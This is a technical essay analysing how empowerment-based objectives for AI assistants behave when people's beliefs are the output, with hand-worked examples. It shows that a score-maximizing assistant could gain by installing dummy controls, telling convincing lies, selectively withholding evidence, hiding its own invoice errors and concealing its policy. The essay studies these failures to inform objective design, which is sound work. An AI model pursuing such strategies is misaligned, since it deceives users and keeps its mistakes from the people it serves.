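Only one heating level is reachable, so state empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The guest observes the same thing whichever button they press, so observation empowerment is also 0. But the guest believes the heating is on high after pressing "high" and on low after pressing "low". They can reach two distinct beliefs, so belief empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

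The next table repeats the calculation for other guests and for a working thermostat. The state and belief-averaged measures use the heating level as the output, while belief empowerment uses the guest's belief about that level. As with the panel, the values were calculated by hand from the definitions.

| Thermostat | The guest believes | State | Observation | Belief-averaged | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
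| Dummy | It works | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Dummy | It has a 1% chance of working | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.01 bits | 1 bit |
| Dummy | It is a dummy | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Working | It works | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Working | It is a dummy | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Both belief measures give the deceived guest in the top row the same score as a guest who knows that their thermostat works. An assistant that maximized belief empowerment could therefore raise its score by installing dummy buttons.

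The two belief measures give different results for the guest in the second row. This guest thinks there is a 1% chance that "high" has put the heating on high, and otherwise expects it to stay on medium. From their point of view, the button sends a message that gets through one time in a hundred, which gives a capacity of 0.01 bits. But belief empowerment counts a belief with 1% on high and a belief with 1% on low as two fully distinct outcomes, however little they differ.

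If this guest waits an hour and the room is no warmer or colder, they will conclude that the thermostat is a dummy, whichever button they pressed. Their belief empowerment measured an hour ahead is therefore 0 bits. The guest who was certain gave an unchanged room a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't define what they should believe after observing one. Their score then depends on how the designer thinks such a person would react, for example by blaming the boiler.

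One could object that the guest's mind is part of the world too, and so belongs in the state. If the state is the pair (Sₙ, Bₙ), the inequality returns, because the belief is then just one part of the final state:

I(a; Bₙ) ≤ I(a; Sₙ,Bₙ).

Both sides equal 1 bit for the deceived guest, so the mathematics holds again. But the guest is no better off, because they still can't control the heating even though their state empowerment has risen from 0 to 1 bit. Anyone reviewing a system that claims to protect "state empowerment" should check whether the state includes people's beliefs.

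### Computing the capacity

Counting outcomes isn't enough to compute empowerment in a noisy world. The usual method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts with a probability for each action and repeatedly shifts probability toward the actions whose outcomes are easiest to distinguish from those of the other actions.

On an example panel, button A always lights the left lamp. Button B is faulty and lights the right lamp half the time and the left lamp the other half.

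1. Give each action a starting probability, say ½ each.
2. Work out how often each outcome occurs overall. The left lamp comes on with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, and the right lamp with probability ¼.
3. For each action, compute d(a) = Σ p(y|a) log₂ [p(y|a)/p(y)]. For A, this is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. For B, it is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale so that the results add to 1. This gives 0.536 for A and 0.464 for B.
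5. Go back to step 2 and continue until the answer settles.

| Round | Probability of A | d(A) | d(B) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

Salge and colleagues use e instead of 2 in step 4, which is correct if step 3 uses natural logarithms. They also warn that an action with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Taking the starting probabilities from a record of what the person usually does would therefore be a mistake, because the calculation would leave out pressing a button they have never noticed.

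The true capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the largest d(a), so the error in the current estimate is at most the gap between them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this gap to decide when to stop. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote instead stop when the algorithm has converged to within 10⁻⁵, which usually takes about 50 rounds.

Each round takes little computation, but the number of action sequences grows quickly. With five possible moves, there are 3,125 sequences of five moves and nearly 10 million sequences of ten. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, the two food sources are eight moves apart, so an agent that looks five moves ahead can't take the far one into account. Looking ten moves ahead would fix this, but they judged that it would take too much computation. The number of policies grows much faster than the number of sequences. With two actions, two possible observations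 and five steps, there are 32 sequences and about 2.1 billion policies. *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* shows how to avoid listing every policy by choosing action probabilities step by step to maximize directed information.

Beliefs add further computation because they can take any value between 0 and 1. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use a grid of beliefs with steps of 0.1. For a belief between two grid points, such as 0.84, their main method interpolates between the values at 0.8 and 0.9. With two food sources, the grid has 11 × 11 = 121 points, and steps of 0.01 would make 10,201. Their method runs a separate capacity calculation for every combination of position, energy and belief, or about 90,000 in all. An assistant would also have to repeat these calculations for each policy it was considering, since changing its own behavior changes the person's channel.

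For their agent, the grid is only an approximation, and they found that a finer one barely changed the results for a related measure. But when belief is the output, rounding beliefs to a grid changes the score. Suppose a person can ask 100 questions, and the answers would leave them with beliefs of 0.500, 0.501 and so on up to 0.599. Without rounding, these are 100 outcomes, or 6.64 bits. Rounded to the nearest 0.1, they are two outcomes, or 1 bit. The same rounding lowers the score from 1 bit to 0 for the guest who gave the thermostat a 1% chance. A designer who uses belief empowerment therefore has to choose how different two beliefs must be for the difference to matter, since this can't be derived from the mathematics.

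The person's update rule is the hardest thing to obtain. Emmons and colleagues offer one simple candidate, a person who "observes naively" and acts as though the assistant never tampers with what they see. If a thermometer shows 37 degrees, this person believes the temperature is 37 degrees and doesn't wonder what the assistant meant by it. Real people will be naive about some things and suspicious of others, and behavior alone may not show which. A visitor who presses A on the panel may want the left lamp and believe the wiring is straight, or want the right lamp and believe it is crossed. To tell these apart, the designer needs to know what the visitor wants or ask them what they think the button does.

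## Influence given what the person believes

Suppose a visitor to the panel tells a designer that the wiring is straight with probability b. Under this belief, pressing A lights the left lamp with probability b, and pressing B lights it with probability 1 − b. This is Shannon's flipping channel with a flip rate of 1 − b, so the visitor's belief-averaged empowerment over the lamps is 1 − H₂(b).

| Belief that the wiring is straight | Belief-averaged empowerment |
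|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.119 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.278 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.531 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.919 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit |

State empowerment is 1 bit in every row, so it gives an assistant no reason to explain the wiring. Belief-averaged empowerment does give it a reason, because telling a visitor who starts at 0.5 and would believe the truth raises the score by 1 bit. Removing someone's last doubts raises the score much more than removing their first ones. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.119 bits, while going from 0.9 to certainty adds 0.469.

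### Why information helps on average

The argument for expecting such an assistant to inform people extends beyond the lamp example because it relies on a general fact, that capacity is convex in the channel. This means that a mixture of channels never has more capacity than the separate channels have on average.

To prove this, let K be the channel that applies, and suppose that the choice of action doesn't depend on K, so I(a;K) = 0. The information that the action shares with K and the output Y together splits in two ways:

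I(a; Y,K) = I(a;K) + I(a;Y|K) = I(a;Y) + I(a;K|Y).

The term I(a;K) is zero and I(a;K|Y) can't be negative, so

I(a;Y) ≤ I(a;Y|K).

The right side is the average, over the possible channels k, of the mutual information in each. None of these can exceed the capacity Cₖ of its own channel, so

I(a;Y) ≤ Σ p(k) Cₖ.

This holds for every way of choosing the action, including the one that maximizes the left side. With that choice, the left side equals the capacity of the mixture, which proves the claim.

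The step from channels to beliefs uses Bayes' rule. A person with belief b expects to hear message m with probability P(m) = Σ b(s) P(m|s), and on hearing it they move to the belief bₘ(s) = b(s) P(m|s) / P(m). Multiplying by P(m) and adding up over all the messages gives

Σ P(m) bₘ(s) = b(s).

The possible later beliefs therefore average out to the present one. The belief-averaged channel weights each state's channel by the person's belief in that state, so the channel at b is a mixture of the channels at the beliefs bₘ. Writing E(b) for belief-averaged empowerment, convexity gives

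E(b) ≤ Σ P(m) E(bₘ).

Truthful information can't lower the score on average. This average describes actual outcomes only if the person's prior matches how often each state occurs and they know how reliable the message is. The message must also leave the world's dynamics unchanged, because a person who learns how a machine works while somebody unplugs it can lose control overall.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, reach the same inequality with a shorter argument. They treat what the agent knows about its situation as side information, available both when it acts and when it reads its sensors. The agent could always ignore this information, so having it cannot lower the agent's capacity. The two sides of the inequality are what *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calls "general empowerment", which averages the channels before scoring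 them, and "average context-dependent empowerment", which scores each channel and then averages the scores.

The score can still fall in a particular case. Suppose a visitor is 90% sure that the wiring is straight, nine panels in ten are straight, and a friend who has glimpsed the wiring reads it correctly 85% of the time. With probability 0.78 the friend says "straight", which raises the visitor's belief to 0.98 and their score from 0.531 bits to 0.863. With probability 0.22 the friend says "crossed", which lowers the belief to 0.61 and the score to 0.038, so about one visitor in five loses nearly all of their empowerment by hearing a reasonable opinion. The average score after asking is 0.681 bits, so asking the friend is still worthwhile.

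Convexity also indicates which facts are worth telling. Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the least information about the world that gives the same average empowerment as knowing everything. For the panel, this is the one bit that specifies the wiring. An assistant that maximizes belief-averaged empowerment would gain nothing by mentioning who made the panel, which seems right. But it would also gain nothing by mentioning that the left lamp shines into a bedroom where a baby is asleep, unless the designer had included the baby in the output.

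Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give an example of information raising such a score. Their simulated agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other a shock, with both arrangements equally likely, and the cue reveals which is which. Going left or right traps the agent, which then keeps observing the same thing whatever it does and so has 0 bits of empowerment. Before the agent visits the cue, left and right offer the same odds of cheese or shock, so they count as one action. With the cue as the second action, the agent has 1 bit. After the cue, all three actions lead to different observations, so it has log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

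Wilson and colleagues call their measure subjective empowerment because it uses the agent's own beliefs about what its actions do. They set these beliefs equal to the true probabilities, so the conditions of the inequality hold. The agent chose actions by expected free energy, which combines its preferences with the value of resolving uncertainty, and its empowerment rose as a by-product.

### Confidently wrong

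The formula 1 − H₂(b) does not depend on the actual wiring. A visitor who is 99% sure that the wiring is straight scores 0.919 bits even if it is crossed and every press lights the lamp they were trying to avoid. Convincing this visitor of the truth would raise the score by only 0.081 bits. If the assistant must also weigh a small drawback, such as the visitor's annoyance at a long explanation, it may do better to leave the mistake uncorrected.

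A lie can even score higher than the truth. Suppose a visitor starts at 50/50, and the panel has a misleading diagram printed on it. The visitor would become 99% sure of a lie that agrees with the diagram but only 90% sure of a truth that contradicts it. The assistant then scores 0.919 bits for the lie and 0.531 for the truth. An assistant that maximizes this score will tell the visitor whichever story is more convincing, whether or not it is true.

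Computing the capacity twice, once with the person's beliefs and once with the true probabilities, does not always reveal a mistaken belief. Wilson and colleagues point out that the more accurate an agent's beliefs are, the closer its subjective empowerment comes to its objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities. But the two can also agree when the beliefs are false. For example, a visitor who is certain of the wrong wiring has 1 bit of each. A small gap is therefore not evidence that a belief is accurate, although a large gap is evidence that the person is mistaken or uncertain.

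The word "subjective" can obscure the difference between having limited information and having wrong beliefs. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues contrasted objective empowerment with the subjective empowerment of an agent that knows only its own sensory history. That agent may be badly informed, but the calculation weights each history by how often it really occurs, so convexity guarantees that more information helps on average. Wilson's definition also covers agents whose beliefs are wrong, and the guarantee doesn't hold for them.

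Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result for worlds that everyone fully observes. If reshuffling which goal leads to which outcome doesn't change a score, that score can't guarantee that anyone attains any of their goals. They warn that partial observability would change their analysis, but belief-averaged empowerment has the same weakness on the panel, because swapping straight and crossed in the visitor's beliefs doesn't change the score.

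### Doubt that an assistant would withhold

An assistant often has evidence but no proof. Suppose the wiring is crossed, the visitor is 99% sure that it is straight, and the assistant has a tester that reads the wiring correctly 99% of the time. The visitor knows how reliable the tester is and updates by Bayes' rule. The next table assumes that the tests are independent and all correctly read "crossed".

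| Tests shown | Belief that the wiring is straight | Belief-averaged empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.919 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.919 bits |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.999 bits |

When a visitor is 99% sure of a mistaken belief about the wiring, one honest test leaves them only 50% sure, and the assistant's score falls from 0.919 bits to 0. Most people would call the visitor's new doubt an improvement, because a visitor who doubts the wiring might look behind the panel or call an electrician, while one who is 99% sure has no reason to. A second test brings the score back to 0.919 bits, and only a third raises it higher than saying nothing would. An assistant that can only create doubt therefore scores best by withholding the evidence.

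This is compatible with the inequality, which says that a truthful message can't lower the expected score. The inequality applies to the average under the visitor's beliefs, while the assistant acts on the average under its own. The visitor expects the tester to read "straight" with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.98. That reading would make them almost certain, with a score of 0.999, while the other reading would leave them with a score of 0. Their expected score after one test is therefore 0.979 bits, higher than the 0.919 they have without it, so they would ask for the test. The assistant already knows that the wiring is crossed, so it expects the tester to read "crossed" 99% of the time and the visitor's score after the test to average 0.010 bits.

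The difference remains even if the visitor's prior is correct and only one panel in a hundred has crossed wiring. Over many panels, an assistant that always shows the reading averages 0.979 bits, and one that never shows it averages 0.919. An assistant that checks the reading first and shows it only if it is "straight" averages 0.997, because it shows the readings that raise the figure and withholds those that would lower it.

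Selective silence works only on visitors who don't notice it. A visitor who knows the assistant's rule will read silence as "crossed" and fall to 50/50, as if they had seen the result. The average then returns to 0.979. The inequality applies here because silence has become a message with known probabilities. How much the assistant can gain by withholding evidence therefore depends on π̂, the person's idea of how the assistant behaves.

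Designers could therefore have the assistant fix its rule for sharing evidence before it learns the facts, and tell people what the rule is. Then, if everyone's prior is correct, a more informative rule never has a lower expected score, but this isn't enough for overconfident people. Suppose visitors are 99% sure that the wiring is straight, but only 70% of panels have straight wiring. Showing them one reading produces an average score of 0.695 bits, compared with 0.919 without it. An assistant could therefore have a reason to hide the tester even if it knew nothing about a particular panel, only that people tend to be overconfident.

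### Learning the wiring too late

A person can also form an accurate belief too late to use it, and capacity is a poor guide to when they form it. Cover and Chiang's *Duality Between Channel Capacity and Rate Distortion With Two-Sided State Information* sets out four cases showing how the capacity of a channel with a hidden state S depends on who knows the state. A person using the panel is the sender when they choose a button and the receiver when they observe the lamp, so for a single press the cases also describe when the person learns the wiring. The last column is calculated by hand for two equally likely wirings.

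| Who knows the state | Capacity | On the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | max over p(x) of I(X;Y) | 0 bits |
| Receiver only (learned after pressing) | max over p(x) of I(X;Y\|S) | 1 bit |
| Sender only | max over p(u,x\|s) of [I(U;Y) − I(U;S)] | 1 bit |
| Both (learned before pressing) | max over p(x\|s) of I(X;Y\|S) | 1 bit |

The extra variable U in the third formula stands for what the sender is trying to convey. In the panel example, U is the lamp they mean to light. Someone who learns the wiring late lights the right lamp only half the time, but their capacity is still one full bit, the same as if they had learned it early, because capacity measures only whether the action can be identified from the outcome afterwards.

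Knowing the state early sometimes increases capacity, because the sender can adjust how often they use each input, but the gain can be very small. Suppose button A is meant to light the left lamp and button B the right one, but one of the buttons, equally likely to be either, is faulty and lights each lamp half the time. A visitor who never learns which button is faulty has a capacity of 0.189 bits. Learning it after pressing raises this to 0.311 bits, and learning it before pressing raises it to 0.322. The visitor therefore gets about nine-tenths of the measured benefit even when they learn which button is faulty too late to choose the other one.

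An assistant can exploit this if the channel's output is whatever the person later observes. If the assistant announces the wiring after each press, the announcement becomes part of the output, and a visitor who was unsure of the wiring scores the whole bit. Similarly, a full and accurate report on a misdirected payment could raise the account holder's score, even though they would have preferred to receive the report before the money left.

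Wilson and colleagues encountered a version of the problem with the standard software model of their maze. In that model, the agent observes its own position as well as any cheese or shock, which makes 24 possible observations. Each action leads to a different position, so the agent can always tell its actions apart, and its empowerment is at its maximum before it has learned where the cheese is. They therefore used a smaller set of observations, and they suggest computing empowerment only over the observations the agent has preferences about. Similarly, if the panel's designer included the visitor's finger on the button in the output, visitors who can see their finger would score 1 bit whatever they believed. Leaving the finger out solves this problem, but not the problem of the visitor who is sure of the wrong wiring.

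### A forager that stays near one food source

The nearest published experiment has no assistant in it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (September 2026) computed empowerment for their foraging agent at every combination of its position and energy, s, and its belief about the food, b:

C(s,b) = max over p(a₁…a₅) of I(a₁…a₅; s₅, ω₅ | s, b).

Here s₅ is the agent's position and energy after a fixed plan of five moves, and ω₅ is its reading of the two food sources. The formula is conditioned on the agent's belief, which determines how likely the agent is to find food if its plan takes it to a source. The calculation also allows for the food changing while the agent walks.

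In the published settings, a full source becomes empty with probability 0.2 at each step, and an empty one refills with the same probability. An agent that leaves a full source should therefore believe the source is full with probability 0.8 after one step, 0.68 after two and 0.54 after five. Each step uses one unit of energy, and standing on a full source adds 15 units, up to a maximum of 30. An agent whose energy reaches 0 can never move again.

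The empowerment-maximizing agent went to one of the sources and stayed near it, exploring only a little. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with two other agents. One minimized expected free energy, like the agent in the T-shaped maze, and also settled near a single source. The other tried to keep its future paths as varied as possible and traveled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps.

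They give two explanations for the empowerment agent's behavior. The first is that an agent near a source has more control and can learn more. The formula supports the part about control. Every plan that misses both sources uses five units of energy, so the results of these plans differ only in position. Near a source, plans also differ in when they reach the food and how long they stay there, so the agent can influence its later energy as well. The second explanation is that the five-move horizon leaves the other source out of reach. They didn't test a longer horizon, so the experiment can't show how much each explanation contributes.

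The grid example also can't separate the agent's attraction to food from its attraction to information, because both are in the same places. A sign in the middle of the grid that showed information about both sources would have separated the two, as the cue does in the T-shaped maze.

For work on assistance, the experiment is mainly evidence that the score can be computed over beliefs in a small world. The agent starts with true beliefs, knows how the food behaves and updates correctly, so it meets the conditions under which information helps on average. Nobody in the grid knows more than the agent or chooses what it hears. False confidence and withheld evidence therefore can't arise, so the results don't show whether an assistant would be honest.

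The formula does predict one case in which an assistant would stay silent. Suppose the assistant could see both sources, and food lasted long enough to be worth the walk. The agent has ten units of energy and is standing on an empty source, and the other source, eight moves away, is full. None of the agent's five-move plans can reach the full source, so its belief about that source has no effect on C(s,b). Telling the agent where the food is would not change its current score, and would affect the score only once the agent had wandered to within five moves of the food.

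## Influence over the beliefs themselves

The forager's score covers its position, its energy and its reading of the food, so the agent's knowledge matters only if it affects those. Belief empowerment makes knowledge itself the output by measuring the channel capacity from what a person does to what they later believe. This is the most literal way to extend empowerment to a person's knowledge. No published measure appears to apply it to a person assisted by an AI system, though several come close.

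Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use a planning method based on the probability of each next position, energy and belief after each action. The capacity of this channel from actions to outcomes would be a form of belief empowerment for a lone forager, but they don't compute it. The formula for their other agent, which seeks varied paths, can also reward the entropy of the agent's next position, energy and belief once the action is fixed, but they set the weight of this term to zero in their simulations. A positive weight would not reward control, because mutual information is H(B) − H(B|a), and the extra term would add the same kind of uncertainty that empowerment subtracts.

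The definition in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) allows the output to be any function of the world's state, which would include beliefs if a designer counted the person's mind as part of that state. Salge and colleagues include the agent's memory in their model as one of the things that determine its actions, but their output is still the sensor. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a reward that depends on beliefs, but agents earn it by predicting what other agents believe.

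### Four facts

Suppose there are four unrelated yes-or-no facts about a person's affairs, such as whether a payment has arrived. The person thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. They can ask an assistant about any or all of the four at once, and the output is what they believe after the reply. This example is invented, like the panel, and its figures were calculated by hand.

An honest assistant that answers only what the person asks gives them 4 bits of empowerment over their beliefs, because they can choose among 2⁴ = 16 sets of questions and each set leads to a different belief.

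If the assistant tells them all four facts no matter what they ask, they end up with the same belief every time, so the score is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Now suppose the assistant answers each question by tossing a coin, and the person believes the answers. Their final belief still shows which questions they asked, because they remain undecided about everything else. The score is again 4 bits.

Finally, suppose the assistant can install any opinion the person requests. For each of the four facts, the person can choose to believe it, disbelieve it or stay undecided, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations of beliefs. The score is 4 × log₂ 3 = 6.34 bits.

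Averaging over the possible facts shows where these bits come from. If F stands for the four facts, the uncertainty about the final belief splits into three parts:

H(B) = I(a;B) + I(F;B|a) + H(B|a,F).

The first part depends on the person's choices, the second on the facts, and the third on chance. With 81 possible beliefs, the total can't exceed 6.34 bits. The table assumes the choices that achieve capacity, with the person asking about each fact half the time or, in the last row, requesting each opinion a third of the time.

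| What the assistant does | Person's choices | Facts | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers truthfully on request | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 6 bits |
| Tells everything | 0 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Answers by coin toss | 4 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| Installs requested opinions | 6.34 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 6.34 bits |

The first column shows belief empowerment. A person gets the highest possible score when their choices account for all 6.34 bits, which leaves the facts with no influence on what they believe.

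### Knowledge and persuasion

The second column shows how much the person learns on average, which differs from belief empowerment and can move in the opposite direction. With the honest assistant, a person who already knows one of the facts scores 3 bits, because asking about it again changes nothing, and a person who knows all four scores 0. For ordinary empowerment, Salge and colleagues say it is "perfectly satisfactory" for the model if an agent knows little about its environment but has high empowerment. When the output is belief, there must be something the person does not already know for them to score above 0 with an honest assistant.

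Here the score measures something closer to access. In the forager's world, the score for the agent's belief about one food source after a single move depends on the agent's position. If the agent is on or next to the source, it can choose whether to check for food, so its belief empowerment is 1 bit. Anywhere else, its belief drifts in the same way whatever it does, so the score is 0. The score is the same whether or not the agent has checked the source before.

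A persuader's influence is different again. It is the capacity of the channel from what the assistant tells the person, u, to what the person then believes:

persuader's influence = max over p(u) of I(u; Bₙ).

If the person believes whatever they hear, the assistant can leave them with any of the 81 beliefs, so its influence is 6.34 bits. An assistant that can only tell the truth or say nothing still has 4 bits, because it can choose which facts to mention. These figures depend on what the assistant could say, so they stay the same whether it answers on request or tells everything, while the person's own score is 4 bits if it answers on request and 0 if it tells everything.

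Researchers have studied quantities related to the persuader's. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) rewards an agent for the effect of its actions on another agent's actions, and describes this influence as a kind of empowerment. Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions, and prove that it equals the empowerment of the agent's environment. For example, if Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's actions, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

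Abel and colleagues suggest that one could also measure the effect of observations on an agent's internal state, such as its beliefs or memories, but leave this to future work. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) builds on their definition, in which the output is actions. A version with beliefs as the output would still measure influence from outside. It could be high for someone who believes everything on a television they can't turn off or switch to another channel, even though their belief empowerment would be 0.

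### What an assistant would do for a higher score

The measure does give an assistant a reason to answer questions. If it can't or won't answer one of the four, the score drops from 4 bits to 3, so an assistant that expects questions has a reason to look up the answers beforehand. The score also stays fairly high for a person with time for at most two questions, who can choose among 11 sets of questions, which gives log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits.

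This score causes a problem when the person hasn't asked, because each fact the assistant volunteers lowers it by 1 bit. Suppose one of the four facts is whether the assistant has been sending invoices to the wrong address. Telling the person would reduce the score from 4 bits to 3. Saying nothing would keep it at 4 even if the person never thinks to ask, because the capacity includes every question they could ask.

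A designer could count only the questions that the person would think of. If they would think of two, they start with 2 bits. An assistant that mentions the other two topics without giving the answers raises the score to 4 bits, while one that also gives their answers leaves it at 2. This version is an improvement because the assistant would point people toward questions, but it would still have no reason to tell them that their invoices are going astray.

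An assistant that refuses to answer anything and shreds the records scores 0 bits, the same as one that tells the person everything. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to an agent's death, which makes sense when the output is a sensor, because nothing a dead agent does can affect what it senses. But when the output is the person's beliefs, a living person who has nothing left to find out also has zero empowerment.

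Timing creates another incentive. Suppose the assistant adds up the score every day, looking one day ahead each time, and the person wants to know all four facts. If it answers all their questions on the first day, it collects 4 bits and then nothing. If it answers only one question a day, it collects

log₂ 5 + log₂ 4 + log₂ 3 + log₂ 2 = 6.91 bits

over four days, because each day the person can choose one of the remaining questions or none. A four-day horizon would remove the first day's difference, since the person could then reach any of the 16 beliefs under either rule. But the designer would have to know how long people's questions take to answer.

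Replacing the maximum with the person's actual behavior wouldn't help, because predictable choices carry no information. A person who always asks about all four facts would score 0, and an assistant would score higher with someone who asked questions at random.

The measure also doesn't depend on whether the person's beliefs are true. The assistant that tosses coins scores the same as the honest one, and so does an assistant that always gives the wrong answer, provided the person believes it. Capacity depends on how many beliefs the person can reach, not on which question leads to which belief, much as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' measure of goal revelation stays the same when outcomes are relabelled. An assistant that installs opinions even scores 2.34 bits higher than the honest one. In practice, this could be an assistant that confirms whatever the person hopes is true.

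These scores depend on the person not noticing how the assistant chooses its answers. Somebody who knows that the answers are coin tosses, or that the assistant will confirm anything, stays undecided and scores 0. This gives an assistant that lies another reason to hide how it works.

The score is higher for people whose minds are easy to change, because the person's mind is the last part of the channel. Someone who completely distrusts the assistant scores 0, even if it is honest. An expert who already knows all four facts also scores 0. An assistant could raise the expert's score to 4 bits by first convincing them that they had misremembered everything, and then answering truthfully on request. The assistant would also benefit if the expert forgot the answers overnight.

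*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) describes agents with one reward for influencing another agent and a separate reward, called impressionability, for being influenced by it. The impressionability reward uses the mutual information between what an agent observes of the other and what it does next. It compares this value over 20 short stretches of interaction with the value over the first 15, so agents gain by becoming more responsive. A designer can see which of the two rewards has risen, whereas belief empowerment is a single number that can rise because a person has better access to information or because they have become more gullible.

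### Choosing what to learn

The best defence of belief empowerment is that control over what one learns is worth having. A person whose parent had Huntington's disease can take a genetic test that shows whether they carry the mutation, but some people would rather not know. Medical ethics calls their claim the right not to know. People may also not want to be told the ending of a film or the answer to a puzzle they are trying to solve. An assistant that announces all of these takes a choice away from the person. Belief empowerment reflects that loss by giving 0 bits for telling everything, whereas a measure of accuracy alone would improve with every unwanted revelation.

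Control over asking also keeps a person from depending on someone else's willingness to tell them things. Wilson and colleagues observe that an agent needs some empowerment to gain any information, which is why the agent trapped in their maze can't learn anything more. A person with no belief empowerment can still learn a great deal from an assistant that tells them everything, but if it stops, they can't find things out for themselves.

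*Position* (2026), a paper about AI as an extension of the mind, gives a related reason to care about how people come to know things. People who used search engines compared sources and dealt with the uncertainty themselves. Chatbots do the searching, filtering and explaining, and return one fluent answer. Research on automation suggests that people tend to accept confident recommendations too readily and check them less, especially when short of time. *Position* describes the change from search engines to chatbots as a transfer of epistemic agency, meaning control over how one's own knowledge is formed.

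This defence supports only part of the score. With the honest assistant, the 4 bits come from choosing whether to learn each fact, which is the choice a right not to know protects. An assistant that installs opinions can add another 2.34 bits by letting the person choose which answer to believe. Someone who takes a genetic test may hope for a particular result, but they are not asking the doctor to make them believe it whatever the test shows.

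Search engines show the same limit. Suppose that for each of the four facts, one website says yes and another says no, and the person believes whichever they read. They can reach all 81 beliefs by choosing which websites to read, so they score 6.34 bits, more than with an honest assistant. Looking for agreeable sources therefore counts as control, and a person who reads both websites and works out which is right gets no extra credit.

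People's choices may also be less free than the formula assumes. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites an argument by Brod that agency in learning with AI is more than having a choice. Learners can decide how to use the system, but the appeal of efficiency, the design of the interface and their own habits of delegation have already shaped that decision. Capacity doesn't account for these pressures, so a student who always asks for the summary gets the same score as one who sometimes reads the book. The paper is also concerned with whether people can tell how well they have understood something, which counting reachable beliefs doesn't measure.

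The right not to know also requires that the person know there is something to decline. The patient knows about the genetic test, but the principal doesn't know that invoices are going astray, and so hasn't declined to hear about them. The customers waiting for those invoices also have an interest in the matter. So the defence gives an assistant a reason to keep quiet about the end of a film, but not about its own mistakes.

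As a compromise, the assistant could say that it has news on a topic and let the person decide whether to hear it. For the four facts, this keeps all 4 bits if the assistant offers to discuss every topic regardless of the answers. If it says "I have something to tell you about the invoices" only when there is a problem, the offer reveals the answer, and the score drops by 1 bit. An assistant that maximizes belief empowerment would therefore prefer to make the same offer every day, which most people would stop reading after a few weeks.

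### Restricting the measure

A designer might try to keep only the part of belief empowerment that the defence supports. The next table applies three ways of doing this to the four facts. The last column counts the facts that the person doesn't know and can no longer find out, assuming the records stay available to check unless the assistant shreds them.

| What the assistant does | Original score | Questions only | Honest signals only | Facts lost for good |
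|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers truthfully on request | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 |
| Tells everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Answers by coin toss | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Installs requested opinions | 6.34 bits | At most 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Refuses to answer and shreds the records | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 |

If the input is restricted to questions, the person can ask whether the payment has arrived but can't order the assistant to make them believe that it has. This removes the advantage of installing opinions. The score for the guest with the dummy thermostat also drops to 0, since pressing a button is not a question. But false answers score as much as true ones, and the wording of questions can restore the advantage of installing opinions. If the assistant agrees with both "It has arrived, hasn't it?" and "It hasn't arrived, has it?", the person again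 has three options for each fact, including not asking, and the score returns to 6.34 bits. To prevent this, the designer would have to define a question by its topic and ignore its wording.

Allowing only Bayesian updates from honest signals deals with false answers. The designer replaces the person's actual belief with the belief they should have, given how the answers really depend on the facts. A coin toss is no evidence about a payment, so it leaves this belief at 50/50 and scores 0. Talking the expert out of what they know wouldn't raise the score either, because the belief they should have wouldn't change without real evidence against it.

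An honest answer can still be almost uninformative. Suppose the assistant replies with a hint that is right 51% of the time, and says so. The person's belief moves from 0.5 to 0.51 or 0.49, so the score is still the full 4 bits, even though each hint provides only about 0.0003 bits of information about the fact. The designer has to choose a minimum difference between beliefs anyway, and that could rule out this case. The replacement also means that the measure no longer describes the person. If they misunderstand a truthful answer, the score is the same as if they had understood it, so the assistant gains nothing by explaining clearly. Volunteering a fact still lowers the score by 1 bit.

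Counting only irreversible losses of access removes that penalty. Under this rule, the assistant loses a point for each fact that the person doesn't know and could have found out if the assistant hadn't acted. It loses nothing by telling them a fact, since they then know it, but it loses a point if it shreds the only record of a fact they don't know. The expert is no longer a problem, because knowing a fact counts as much as being able to look it up.

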